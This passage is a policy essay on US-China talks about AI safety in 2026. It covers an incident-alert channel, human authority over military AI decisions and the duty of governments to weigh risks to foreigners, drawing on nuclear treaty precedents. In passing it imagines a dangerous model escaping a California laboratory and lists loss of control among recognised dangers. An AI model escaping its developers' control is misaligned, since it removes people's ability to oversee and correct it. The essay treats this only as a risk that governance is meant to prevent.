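The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Xi visited Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "Super Intelligence". They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

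The US and Chinese governments have exceptional power over catastrophic AI risk because most of the leading developers are in their countries. But their talks on AI grew out of wider negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchanges as part of consultations on the economy and trade. Negotiators could trade a safety measure for a tariff cut, and people in other countries would bear the consequences.

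The new incident channel connects only two governments. If a dangerous model escaped from a laboratory in California, the channel would alert Beijing but not Ottawa or Mexico City. The rule for nuclear accidents is broader. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Later that year governments agreed a convention that requires a state to notify every country that a radioactive release may physically affect.

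Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is a rule about who makes a decision, and a human can authorise an extremely dangerous one. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays from Xinhua, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

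A shared limit looked unlikely. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The US government had also just tightened its chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Their next meeting was due in Miami in mid-December.

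### Putting one's own citizens first

Defenders of national rules can reply that a government exists to serve its own people, who pay its taxes and, in a democracy, elect it. Few people expect the US health department to spend as much on patients in Peru as on patients in Ohio.

That is a good reason for a government to favour its citizens when it hands out benefits, but a weaker one for exposing foreigners to danger. A father's right to spend his money on his own children doesn't entitle him to endanger other people's children by speeding past their school. Robert Goodin argued in a 1988 article on duties to fellow countrymen that governments in some ways owe foreigners more restraint, since they may tax and conscript their own citizens but generally not foreigners abroad.

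The reply about delay is stronger. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create the UN panel and dialogue, but the first meeting was 22 months away and could last no more than two days. If governments had waited for a world agreement, developers would have continued to decide how much risk was acceptable. A national limit is therefore better than none, much as a company's limit is better than none where no regulator has acted.

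Even without a world agreement, governments could count foreign deaths equally when they set a risk limit, and publish the draft for comment from abroad. The Espoo Convention of 1991, a mainly European treaty on projects such as nuclear plants that may damage the environment in another country, is a precedent for foreign comment. The government planning the project must notify the affected country, give its public a chance to comment and take the comments into account. The planning government keeps the final decision, so a similar procedure for AI would not give anyone else control of American or Chinese systems.

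The fear that a rival will build first is harder to answer. Each government can invoke it about the other, as competing developers do, and neither can remove it alone. The GCSP article suggests starting with the few dangers that most governments already recognise: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It proposes extra scrutiny for models trained with more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, tests before release, and incident reports within about 72 hours. These steps would be easier to negotiate than an acceptable probability of catastrophe, but each government would still decide how to respond to a bad test result.

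A small group of states can sometimes protect everyone. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and most other countries later joined. Few people elsewhere had reason to complain that they had not been consulted, because the treaty reduced their exposure to fallout. The US and Chinese governments would likewise need much less permission from the rest of the world to restrain their own AI developers than to let them take a one-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe.

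The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep nuclear weapons while its other members agreed not to acquire them, and India refused to join partly because it considered this discriminatory. WAICO's members would likewise have good reason to refuse an agreement in which the United States and China limited everyone's most dangerous models but kept the benefits for their own companies.
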